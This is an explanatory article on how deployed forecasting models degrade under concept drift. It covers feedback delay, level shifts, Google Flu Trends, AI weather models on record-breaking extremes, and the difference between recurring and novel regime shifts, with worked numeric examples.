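# How deployed forecasting models fail under concept drift, and how recurring shifts differ from novel ones

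## The forecasting stream and what concept drift means

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, for instance, and shops forecast sales. Engineers now typically fit a statistical model or a neural network to historical data, then run it on new data as it arrives. When a factory opens or half a city starts working from home, the new data stops following the patterns in the training data, and the forecasts get worse.

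Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift. A regime is a period when the data follow one stable pattern (most of the drift literature says "concept"), and a shift is a change from one regime to another. Some shifts return to an earlier regime, as happens every weekend, so past data contain many examples to learn from. A first lockdown, however, has no precedent in the data.

### Observe, update, predict

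At time t, a forecasting model takes as input X_t, the most recent L observations, called the look-back window. It forecasts the next H steps, called the horizon, and Y_t is the values that actually occur over those steps. Each observation may be a single number or a vector with one value for each sensor or customer. Some models forecast one step, feed that forecast back in as input, and repeat, so errors accumulate. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, follow the more common practice of forecasting all H steps at once, which tends to work better over long horizons.

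Nobody can check a full forecast, though, until its horizon has passed. With H = 3, a forecast issued at step 5 covers steps 6, 7 and 8, so the full comparison has to wait until step 8. This wait of H steps is the feedback delay. For an hourly series with a horizon of 96 steps, it lasts four days.

*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting cycle in its strict form. At each step t, a new observation arrives and completes the horizon of the forecast made H steps earlier. The model updates on that forecast's input and the values that followed it, (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), and then forecasts the next H values from X_t.

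Despite the delay, the model has fresh data, since X_t runs up to the present and the latest observations are also at the end of Y_{t−H}. But it lacks a complete example of what follows a window like the present one. Much of the research on data streams developed under an easier assumption, that the true answer for one step becomes available at the next. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, describes this assumption as the usual one. It is equivalent to a feedback delay of H = 1, and a method that does well under it may do much worse when the answer takes 96 steps to arrive.

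To score forecasts, researchers start from the residual, the observed value minus the forecast. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the residuals and ignores their signs. Mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

MAE = average of |observed − forecast|

MSE = average of (observed − forecast)²

Both averages cover every step of the horizon, every series and every forecast in the test. Four forecasts that each miss by 2 have an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. If three are perfect and the fourth misses by 8, the MAE is still 2 but the MSE is 16. A few very bad days after a shift can therefore dominate the MSE while barely changing the MAE.

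Zhao and Shen measured how much this delay increases forecast error. They ran three neural forecasters on five public datasets, with horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps, and updated each model in two ways. One way used the newest pair whose target values had all arrived, as a real deployment must. The other used (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}), as though all the target values arrived after a single step, which earlier online methods had in effect assumed. Respecting the delay raised MSE by 107 per cent on average, and the increase generally grew with the horizon. It was only 1 per cent for PatchTST, a transformer-based model, on electricity consumption at 24 steps, but 794 per cent for OneNet, which blends two forecasters, on one of the other datasets at 48 steps.

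Zhao and Shen take this gap as a sign that the data drift between the last finished pair and the present. Drift probably explains part of the gap, but some of it must be leakage, because Y_{t−1} shares all but one of its values with Y_t. At a horizon of 48, the impossible strategy trains on 47 of the 48 values it is about to forecast. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) makes the same criticism of the field's evaluations, which scored models on time steps already used to update them. Evaluation practice has since become stricter, and Li and colleagues impose the full delay on every method they compare.

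### A regime as a probability distribution

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, take a regime to be a joint probability distribution, P_t(X,Y), which gives the probability at time t of each combination of input and outcome. Concept drift has occurred between times t and u when

P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

They wrote mainly with classification in mind, where X might describe a taxpayer and Y might indicate whether that taxpayer complies with the law. In forecasting, X is the look-back window and Y is the horizon.

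A forecaster cannot apply this definition directly, because a thermometer, for example, gives one reading at noon, not a distribution of noon readings. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) examine the consequences in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*. To estimate P_t, a forecaster has to pool observations from around time t, but a narrow window holds only a few values, which depend on each other, and a wide one may include a different regime. They call this trade-off an uncertainty principle, and under drift, more data does not remove it.

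They also separate drift from non-stationarity, which in statistics means that a process's distribution changes over time. A series might start at +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin and switch sign once, at a random time. Over many runs, half are at +1 at any given time and half at −1, so the process is stationary. But every run contains an obvious jump, and a deployed forecaster receives data from only one run.

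Dependence on the past is not drift either. Today's temperature resembles yesterday's even in a stable climate, and *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) makes the general point that such dependence can exist within one unchanging regime. Read proves roughly the converse, that a stream with drift must show dependence over time, because knowing the most recent regime helps in guessing the current one.

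### Inputs, outcomes, and why the two blur

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. Webb and colleagues call a change in P(X) covariate drift and a change in P(Y|X) class drift, and they call either one "pure" when the other factor doesn't change. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives time-series examples in which a sensor replacement or a change of season may alter P(X) alone, while an outside intervention may alter P(Y|X).

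The distinction matters because a change in P(Y|X) makes the learned rule wrong, while a change in P(X) alone leaves the rule correct but applies it to inputs that may have been rare in the training data. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) reserves "concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) and calls changes in P(X) "temporal shift". The broader definition of concept drift, any change in P(X,Y), is safer for forecasting, where the two kinds of change are hard to separate.

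Changes in P(Y|X) are hard to separate from changes in P(X) because X and Y are windows cut from the same series, so today's outcome is part of tomorrow's input. For example, a series in which each value is 10 plus half the previous value, plus some noise, settles around 20. If the 10 becomes 15, P(Y|X) changes, since the same input now leads to an outcome 5 higher. But the average then climbs from 20 to 25, 27.5 and 28.75, approaching 30, and P(X) changes too as the look-back windows fill with values that used to be rare.

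Now suppose the change starts in the inputs, because a recalibrated meter begins to read 10 per cent high. The outcomes come through the same meter, so the rule connecting one reading to the next also changes, to 11 plus half the previous reading. If a series settles down and the window holds everything relevant to what comes next, a lasting change in P(X) cannot happen without a change in P(Y|X).

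In a series that never settles, P(X) can keep changing while the rule stays constant, as when each value is one more than the last. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns that any two separate windows of a steadily rising series will differ statistically, even if nothing else about the data has changed. The assumption that only P(X) changes is harder to satisfy in most other series because, as *Transferable Time-Series Forecasting under Causal Conditional Shift* (2021) argues, time steps depend on one another.

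Researchers disagree somewhat over whether a single series can undergo a change in P(Y|X). Zhao and colleagues treat such a change as involving several series, because they define it through the relation between the target and outside variables. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) shows one electricity customer whose similar look-back windows precede quite different horizons. For practical purposes, this example shows that a single series can undergo such a change, though it does not prove that the customer's habits changed. A window that omits relevant information, such as tomorrow being a holiday, will also have more than one possible future, and the forecaster cannot distinguish the two cases from the window alone.

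Berthelier and colleagues also tested a common remedy, which rescales each look-back window by its own mean and standard deviation and then undoes the rescaling on the forecast. On electricity data from unseen customers and dates, with L = 168 and H = 24, MSE was 23.55 with one fixed scaling for all windows and 0.93 with a separate scaling for each. On road traffic data, separate scaling raised MSE from 6.51 to 7.30. Rescaling adjusts for changes in the level and spread of the inputs, but it does not correct for a change in P(Y|X). It can also remove useful information. For example, if a quantity has a ceiling, a window just below it and one far below it may look identical after rescaling but have different futures.

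### How fast, how long, how far

Webb and colleagues describe a stream as a sequence of stable regimes with transitions between them. Drift is abrupt when the transition takes no longer than some threshold, as in a market crash, and extended when it takes longer, as in a recession. Drift is gradual when the distribution changes by no more than a set amount over any short interval of the transition. The user has to choose all these thresholds, and sensible values differ between streams.

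"Gradual" has a second meaning in the literature, which Read adopts. In this sense, observations alternate between the old regime and the new one, with the new one appearing increasingly often. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift. Their example is a data stream that switches between a faulty sensor and its replacement while technicians test the new unit.

Blip drift is an abrupt change into a regime that lasts only very briefly. An online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, the day of discounts after Thanksgiving, are a good example. A blip differs from an outlier, which is one odd value; the Monday figures are a whole run of observations that belong together. A model that adapts to them, and then fails to change back, will be wrong on Tuesday. (The formula printed for blip drift bounds the gap before the next regime. The verbal definition, which concerns how long the blip itself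 lasts, is the one to follow.)

In forecasting, even when the series changes abruptly, the pairs of windows change gradually, because L + H − 1 consecutive pairs contain values from both before and after the change. With L and H both at 96, 191 pairs belong to neither regime.

The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distribution at its start and the distribution at its end. After a small abrupt drift, it probably makes sense to refine the existing model, and after a large one it may be better to train a new one. If the distribution changes and then returns to its starting point, the magnitude over that period is zero, however large the changes in between.

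In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues measure the magnitude of drift in real data by comparing intervals of time instead of instants. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. If a road is congested on 50 per cent of mornings in spring and 80 per cent in autumn, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no outcome in common score 1. Scores tend towards 1 as the number of variables grows, so a high score for a stream with many sensors means little by itself.

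The amount of drift measured depends heavily on the choice of interval. In a dataset of airline flights, the same researchers found large changes from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, and much smaller ones between successive weekdays. They found hardly any drift between the first whole week and the second.

In an invented series with the same kind of weekly rhythm, daily demand averages 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends, with noise of standard deviation 5. One day, average weekday demand falls permanently to 80, while the weekend average stays at 60.

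## How a forecast goes wrong when the data change

### A new average

Suppose a model learned the weekday average from 100 weekdays, all before the change. It keeps forecasting demand of about 100 for every weekday, although weekday demand now averages 80. Its weekend forecasts stay correct. Weekday demand has had a level shift, which is a change in the average of a series while its other patterns stay the same. Electricity demand fell similarly in many places during the first lockdowns of 2020.

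Call the old average m, the new one m′ and the forecaster's estimate of the old one m̂. A residual after the shift then has three parts:

observed − forecast = noise + (m − m̂) + (m′ − m)

The noise averages zero, and so does the estimation error, m − m̂, if the forecaster had a fair sample. If the two are also independent, squaring the residual and averaging makes the cross-products vanish, which leaves

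expected squared error = variance of the noise + average of (m − m̂)² + (m′ − m)²

In the demand series, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the first term is 25. The forecast averages 100 independent weekdays, so the middle term, the estimation error, is 25/100, or 0.25. The gap between the averages is 20, so the third term is 20², or 400. The MSE on weekdays therefore rises from 25.25 to 425.25. More data from the old regime would barely help, since a thousand weekdays would cut the middle term to 0.025 but leave the third unchanged.

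The residuals also stop cancelling out. Before the shift, about half are positive and half negative. Afterwards they average −20 with a standard deviation of about 5, so only about 3 in 100,000 weekdays have a positive residual. A supplier who buys power to match the forecasts will overbuy by about 100 units a week. Noisier data would also raise the MSE, but the residuals would still fall on both sides of zero.

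Feeding the model recent observations does not necessarily fix this. In the earlier series, the rule changed from 10 plus half the previous value to 15 plus half the previous value. Starting from the new level of 30, a model that still uses the old rule forecasts 25, then 22.5, then 21.25, approaching the old level of 20. These forecasts are too low by 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and the error approaches 10 at long horizons. When the next observation comes in at about 30, the model again forecasts a fall towards 20, so a chart would show a level series with each successive forecast dropping away from it.

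The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built much of their theory of forecast failure on this behaviour. Many economic models contain a long-run average, or a long-run relation between variables, to which their forecasts return. If that average moves, the forecasts keep returning to the old one. Changes that don't move the average do much less damage. Suppose the noise in the same series has a variance of 1. If the "half" becomes 0.8 and the constant adjusts to keep the average at 20, the old rule is still right on average, and its one-step MSE rises only from 1 to 1.25. If the average moves from 20 to 30 instead, the MSE rises from 1 to 26.

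The theory also explains why crude methods sometimes beat elaborate ones after a shift. A crude method for the demand series is to forecast that each weekday will match the one before. In a stable regime this doubles the noise, so the MSE is about 50, against 25.25 for the learned average. On the first day after the drop, the crude method's expected squared error is 450. It returns to 50 on the second day, while the learned average's error stays at 425.25 until somebody re-estimates the average.

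### A relation that held only in season

A model can also fail because it relied on a variable that was only correlated with its target. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which used the volume of certain web searches to estimate the current share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published that share, but about two weeks late.

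Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, trace the problem to how Google chose those searches. Its engineers looked through some 50 million search terms for the ones that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will fit well only because they are popular in winter. The engineers removed the obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, but the first version of the model was still partly detecting winter rather than flu.

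A hypothetical model estimates the percentage of doctor visits due to flu by adding half the volume of flu searches to half the volume of searches for a winter pastime. Both volumes are scaled to run from 0 in summer to 4 at the peak of an ordinary winter. Flu also accounts for 4 per cent of visits at that peak, so the model fits year after year. If flu then reaches 4 per cent in summer, when pastime searches are at 0, the model's estimate is only 2 per cent. In a winter when flu peaks at only 1 per cent, pastime searches still reach 4 and the estimate is 2.5 per cent. The model underestimates the summer outbreak and overestimates the weak winter one because pastime searches follow the season rather than flu.

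The H1N1 influenza pandemic reached the United States in spring 2009, and Google Flu Trends missed it. The training data contained several winters of flu and no comparable outbreak outside winter, so there was no way to separate the effect of flu on searches from the effect of the season. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating a correlation with the target as probably spurious if it appears only sporadically. Searches for a winter pastime would pass this test, because they rise and fall with flu every year until an outbreak occurs outside winter.

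Google revised the model, which later erred in the other direction. According to the abstract of *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer said they were 130 per cent too high at that winter's peak. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to the paper's count, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*

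Winter searches probably do not explain all of this. Lazer and colleagues point to changes in Google's search engine, which began suggesting further search terms in 2011 and offering possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever in 2012. Both changes could lead healthy people to make more of the searches that the model counted. The same volume of searches would then correspond to less flu than before, which is a change in P(Y|X).

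Errors that run in the same direction for two years are easy to correct, at least in principle. Lazer and colleagues found that recalibrating the model regularly and combining it with the CDC's delayed figures gave substantially better estimates than either source alone. If the last official figure shows that the model was 2 points too high, forecasters can subtract 2 from the current estimate. This correction would have removed most of the later overestimation, but it would have helped less at the start of the 2009 outbreak, when the most recent official figures still described the weeks before it.

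### Weather outside the training data

A neural network fits a function to its training examples, and little constrains that function beyond the range of those examples. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this problem because AI models can be compared with physics-based ones. Physics-based models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which hold in a record heatwave as well as on an ordinary day. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction that combines historical observations with a physical model.

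In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model, FourCastNet, on the weather of 1979 to 2015, but deliberately left out every sample in which sea-level pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Cyclones with lower central pressure are stronger, so this removed roughly all those of Categories 3 to 5. They trained other copies on the full data, and others on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong cyclones kept. All the copies then forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

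The copies trained on data that included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The copies trained without them barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started these copies from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken and its pressure would rise back towards values above 988 hPa. A forecaster makes much the same mistake when it predicts a return to 20 while its series stays around 30. The usual scores would not have revealed the failure on strong cyclones, since all the copies did about equally well on global weather and weaker cyclones.

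Other copies of the model were trained on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They forecast much more intensification there than the copies trained with no strong cyclones at all, so the model could apply some of what it had learned from the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, even though their pressure falls just as low, because different processes drive them and their winds relate to pressure differently. Whether an input is new to a model therefore depends on the combination of variables, and the range of any one variable is a poor guide.

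Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several models on naturally occurring records. They counted a record whenever temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 went beyond anything in 1979 to 2017 for the same map cell and calendar month. Over land, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce many records. In ordinary conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On the records, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.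 Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts.

Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect forecaster. The three AI models are trained on squared or absolute error, which rewards a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so the forecast looks 3 °C too low. On days that pass 42 °C, it looks almost 5 °C too low on average. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because someone whose score depends only on extreme days does best by exaggerating.

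Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and repeated the comparison for a version of GraphCast, using cases where both forecasts went beyond the record and measures that count false alarms. HRES stayed ahead. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that the two kinds of forecast have different targets. HRES simulates one course of the weather, while the AI models aim for an average, which smooths extremes away. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found another weakness in the comparison when they re-examined the 2020 forecasts. At two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but larger errors when they were checked against the starting conditions of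 HRES. HRES was better against both only in predicting how strong record winds would be.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022. They scored only the part of each forecast distribution beyond the old record, and they included days without a record so that false alarms would count. When checked against the ERA5 reanalysis, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based one on heat at two days ahead, and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold. At ten days the advantage shrank to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. On wind at two days, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, was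 29 per cent worse.

Wessel and colleagues counted the heat records that exceeded every member of an ensemble, which a forecaster relying on that ensemble would have missed. These made up 39 to 45 per cent of heat records for the physics-based ensemble, 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for another AI ensemble, WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent. Much of its trouble with records therefore came from how it represented uncertainty, which can be corrected using past errors alone. Even after the correction, the AI ensembles did better on scores that also count false alarms.

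Forecasts of the very largest records are harder to judge, because only 28 heat records in 2022 beat the old record by two standard deviations or more. WeatherNext 2 scored much better than the physics-based ensemble at that threshold, but its advantage came from the days when no such record occurred. On the 28 cases, Van Velthoven and colleagues found its forecasts 18 per cent worse than the ensemble's. Wessel and colleagues found that the ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted over eight times too many of the largest ones. The two groups used different thresholds and different datasets as the truth, and the results seem quite sensitive to both.

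Current models have improved most at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better location forecasts than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model trained on it may have learned to forecast storms that are too weak. In that case, the error would come from the training data and would not be evidence that the model's ability to extrapolate is limited.

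Published studies disagree on whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking weather. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messorri, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in November 2026 and concluded that physics-based models still forecast these events better. But only a handful of the 73 address such events, almost all of those test models that give a single forecast, and the review excluded preprints. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single-forecast AI models did better than physics-based models on records when scored on how accurate each forecast could be after recalibration. On current evidence, the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond local records looks wrong for temperature and unresolved for wind.

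A local record may not be new to a global model, though. Messori and colleagues describe Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. The experiment with withheld cyclones tests a novel shift more directly, since no comparable storm remained anywhere in the training data, but it used one early model that gives single forecasts. A demand forecaster trained on one city is closer to that experiment than to the Dubai forecast, because it has no data from other regions.

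### Slow ageing

Forecasts can also deteriorate without any event that an operator would notice. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of machine-learning model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tracked how their errors changed with time since training. Quality declined in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got gradually worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. The models were small by present standards, and the 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how severe the declines were.

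In weather forecasting, drift can add very little error. Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic*, fitted simple linear models to data from the 1950s and from the 2000s, then used both to forecast the next day's weather from 2020 to 2024. Because both were tested on the same days, a difference in error cannot come from one having harder weather to forecast. Zhou measured the error as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE.

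Over western Europe, models that forecast tomorrow's pressure from today's pressure at the same place had 0.09 per cent more error if they were trained on data from the 1950s. When the models also used neighbouring map cells, the increase was 0.25 per cent. It rose to about 3 per cent for variations lasting longer than six days and was practically zero for the passing weather systems that last between two and a half and six days. Zhou also gives 1.81 per cent for unfiltered data without reconciling it with the 0.25, so the overall figure is uncertain, though small either way. In the demand series, by comparison, the level shift quadrupled the weekday RMSE.

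Poorer data, rather than a changing climate, may explain some of this small penalty. ERA5 is less reliable for the years before satellites, and a model fitted to poorer data will probably forecast worse in any period. For slow variations in pressure, the older models forecast worse than the newer ones at 66 per cent of the points on a map of the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, but they did better around the Caribbean.

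Some differences between regimes are larger than the averages suggest. In western European summers, the extra error from using the older temperature model was 51 per cent larger on the hottest quarter of days than on the coolest. On the Great Plains of North America, the extra error depended on El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. The older model added only 0.003 °C of error to winter temperatures in neutral years, but 0.46 °C in El Niño winters. An operator who checked the older model only in a neutral winter would have missed the El Niño error.

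## What separates a recurring shift from a novel one

Weekends and El Niño both recur, and past data contain examples of each. Weekends come every seven days, but El Niño returns every few years on no fixed schedule, so a forecaster can't tell from a calendar when the next one will start.

### Regimes that return

Webb and colleagues number the stable regimes of a stream in order. Regime a starts at time S_a and ends at time E_a, and D(t,u) is the distance between the distributions at times t and u. A stream contains a recurrence when two of its regimes have the same distribution:

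D(S_a, S_b) = 0 for some a ≠ b

A shift into regime b is recurring if D(S_a, S_b) = 0 for some earlier regime a, and novel if D(S_a, S_b) > 0 for every earlier regime a. In the demand series, the shift into the first weekend was therefore novel, and the shift into every later weekend was recurring.

Requiring a distance of exactly zero is too strict for real data, since no two weekends are identical. Someone has to choose a tolerance, and that choice partly determines which shifts count as novel. If earlier weekends averaged 60, a weekend that averages 61 is a recurrence under a tolerance of 2 but a new regime under a tolerance of 0.5.

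Drift is cyclical when the regimes return in a set order. If a cycle has i regimes, then D(S_a, S_{a+i}) = 0 for every a. The demand series has i = 2, and a climate with four seasons has i = 4. A cycle can keep its order while its timing varies, so Webb and colleagues separate five things that may stay constant from one cycle to the next:

| What is constant | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of the regime | S_{a+i} − S_a is the same in every cycle | A shop opens at the same time every day |
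| Onset of the drift out of the regime | E_{a+i} − E_a is the same in every cycle | The shop closes at a set time, and the last customers then drift out |
| Duration of the regime | E_a − S_a = E_{a+i} − S_{a+i} | A shop's occasional sales always last 24 hours |
| Duration of the transition | S_{a+1} − E_a = S_{a+i+1} − E_{a+i} | An athlete's vital signs take the same time to settle after each set of exercises |
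| Frequency | Regime a, moved forward by a time m, overlaps regime a+i | Winter comes once a year, but starts early or late |

They claim that, of all the types of drift they define, only these types are inherently predictable, because each involves a constant that a learner could infer from earlier cycles. Each constant helps predict only one thing, so a forecaster who knows that sales last 24 hours can predict when the current sale will end but not when the next will begin. Fixed frequency restricts timing even less than its name suggests, since a 90-day winter could start up to 90 days early or late and still qualify by overlapping last year's winter moved forward by a year.

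Whether a regime has occurred before is also separate from how quickly it arrives. Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023), in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*, say a recurring drift can be sudden or gradual, and periodic or irregular. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) instead lists recurrent drift beside sudden and gradual drift, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden drift. The weekly change from Friday to Saturday is both sudden and recurrent, and forecasters handle it well.

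Two recent papers on forecasting define recurrence differently from each other. Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, stay close to the older definition. If C(t) is the regime in force at time t, recurrence means that there are three times t₁ < t₂ < t₃ with

C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂)

The regime at t₂ matters because a model that keeps learning while the t₁ regime is absent may lose what it learned about that regime. *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Hong, Chae et al., 2026) instead calls drift recurring when the transition resembles earlier ones, as when traffic falls from Friday to Saturday much as it did a week before. It calls drift "emergent" when previously unobserved events, such as a pandemic or a new public transport line, produce entirely new patterns.

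A shift can be recurring under one definition and novel under the other. After the permanent fall in the demand series, demand drops from 80 on Friday to 60 on Saturday. The weekend regime is familiar, but no earlier Friday was followed by a drop of 20. A forecaster that recalls the old weekend average of 60 is right, while one that subtracts the usual 40 from Friday's demand is 20 too low. If demand had instead risen by 50 on every day of the week, it would drop from 150 on Friday to 110 on Saturday. The drop of 40 would be familiar, but neither regime would have occurred before. The first forecaster would then be 50 too low, and the second would be right. The more useful definition therefore depends on what the forecaster stores.

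### The regime as an input

Suppose that, before the permanent fall, a model forecasts tomorrow's demand from today's demand alone. When today's demand is 60, tomorrow's is 60 if today is Saturday and 100 if today is Sunday. The two cases are equally common, so the forecast with the lowest MSE is 80, which is wrong by 20 every time. If the model also receives an input c that marks tomorrow as a weekday or a weekend day, the error disappears.

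The same step works for any regime that the data already contain. Without c, the relation between input and outcome at time t is a mixture:

P_t(y|x) = sum over c of P(y|x,c) · P_t(c|x)

In a recurring shift, the rule within each regime c, P(y|x,c), stays the same, and only the mixture of regimes changes. A model without c as an input estimates P(y|x), which drifts as the mixture changes. Adding c gives the model one fixed rule to learn, so a recurring shift is just a change in one of its inputs.

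Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, already treated drift as the effect of a hidden context that changes. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, assume that data within a context are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption is too strong for most time series, but the argument only needs the rule within each context to stay fixed. Lesort and colleagues also distinguish a closed world, which has a finite set of contexts, from an open-ended one. For example, a robot exploring a building is in a closed world. It will eventually have seen every room, and can then only re-enter rooms it knows.

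A novel shift is a room that the robot has not seen. Suppose the demand series falls because a factory closes, and the engineers had the foresight to include an input c that is 0 while the factory is open and 1 after it closes. A simple model might be

demand = 100 − 40 · weekend + d · c · weekday

where weekend and weekday are each 1 or 0. In the training data c is always 0, so every value of d fits equally well. The right value is −20, but the data give no reason to prefer it to +50. A fitting procedure that penalises large coefficients will choose d = 0, and the model will go on forecasting 100.

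Statistical tests have the same limitation. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test for changes in the data that a chosen context, such as the time of day, does not explain. The test compares recent data with earlier data from similar contexts. It requires weak overlap, which means that every context in the recent data must have had some chance of appearing in the earlier data. The earlier data may also include other contexts.

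The argument also requires c to take the same values repeatedly. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) characterises drift as statistical dependence between data and time. Adding the exact time t as an input would therefore remove all drift in theory, because P(y|x,t) is a single fixed function. But every forecast would then be for a value of t that has never occurred before. The day of the week and the month are useful inputs because their values repeat.

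In practice, c may go unobserved. Webb and colleagues give the example of a phone app that someone uses differently at home and at work. If the app does not record location, a model can infer the change only from the new pattern of use, after it has begun. Calendar labels are also incomplete, since "Monday" does not indicate that snow has closed the schools. A long enough look-back window can replace a label, though. Seven days of demand show where the last weekend fell, so a model can use them to infer which day comes next.

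Some regimes recur so rarely that the data contain few examples, as with Christmas, which occurs only three times in three years of data. If demand on Christmas Day differed from year to year only by noise with a standard deviation of 5, an average of three would give an expected squared error of 25 + 25/3, or about 33, modestly higher than the 25.25 for the weekday average in the demand series. But Christmas Day also changes weekday. In training data from 2023 to 2025 it falls on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Thursday, while in 2026 it falls on a Friday and runs into the weekend. Adding details such as the weekday to c leaves fewer examples for each of its values.

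Whether a returning shift is practically novel to a model also depends on how much history the operator keeps. A model trained on only the latest 90 days begins each winter with no data from previous ones. Zhan and colleagues' method stores a separate forecaster for each regime but deletes any that stay idle too long, so it has to relearn a regime that returns after the deletion. They also point out that electricity data can reveal private habits, and an operator may not be allowed to keep the raw records. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues note that most stream-learning algorithms relearn old regimes from scratch, which takes extra computation and leads to errors in the meantime.

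### Two forecasters compared

The demand series shows how much the choice of method depends on the type of shift. This comparison of two forecasters ignores the noise. One always forecasts the weekday and weekend averages it learned before the fall, 100 and 60. The other forecasts that each day will match the day before.

In a normal week the frozen averages are always right. The forecaster that repeats yesterday's demand is wrong by 40 on Saturday and 40 on Monday, an average error of about 11.4 a day over the week. After weekday demand falls to 80, the frozen averages are wrong by 20 on each of the five weekdays, or about 14.3 a day. The forecaster that repeats yesterday's demand is now wrong by 20 on Saturday and 20 on Monday, or about 5.7 a day.

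| Mean absolute error per day | Normal week | Week after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weekday and weekend averages | 0 | 14.3 |
| Repeat yesterday | 11.4 | 5.7 |

The ranking reverses, and a single score for the whole test period can hide this. In a 52-week test where the fall comes at the start of a week, the frozen averages still have the lower error over the year if at least 23 weeks came before the fall. An operator who relied on that score would end up using the method that is now wrong every weekday.

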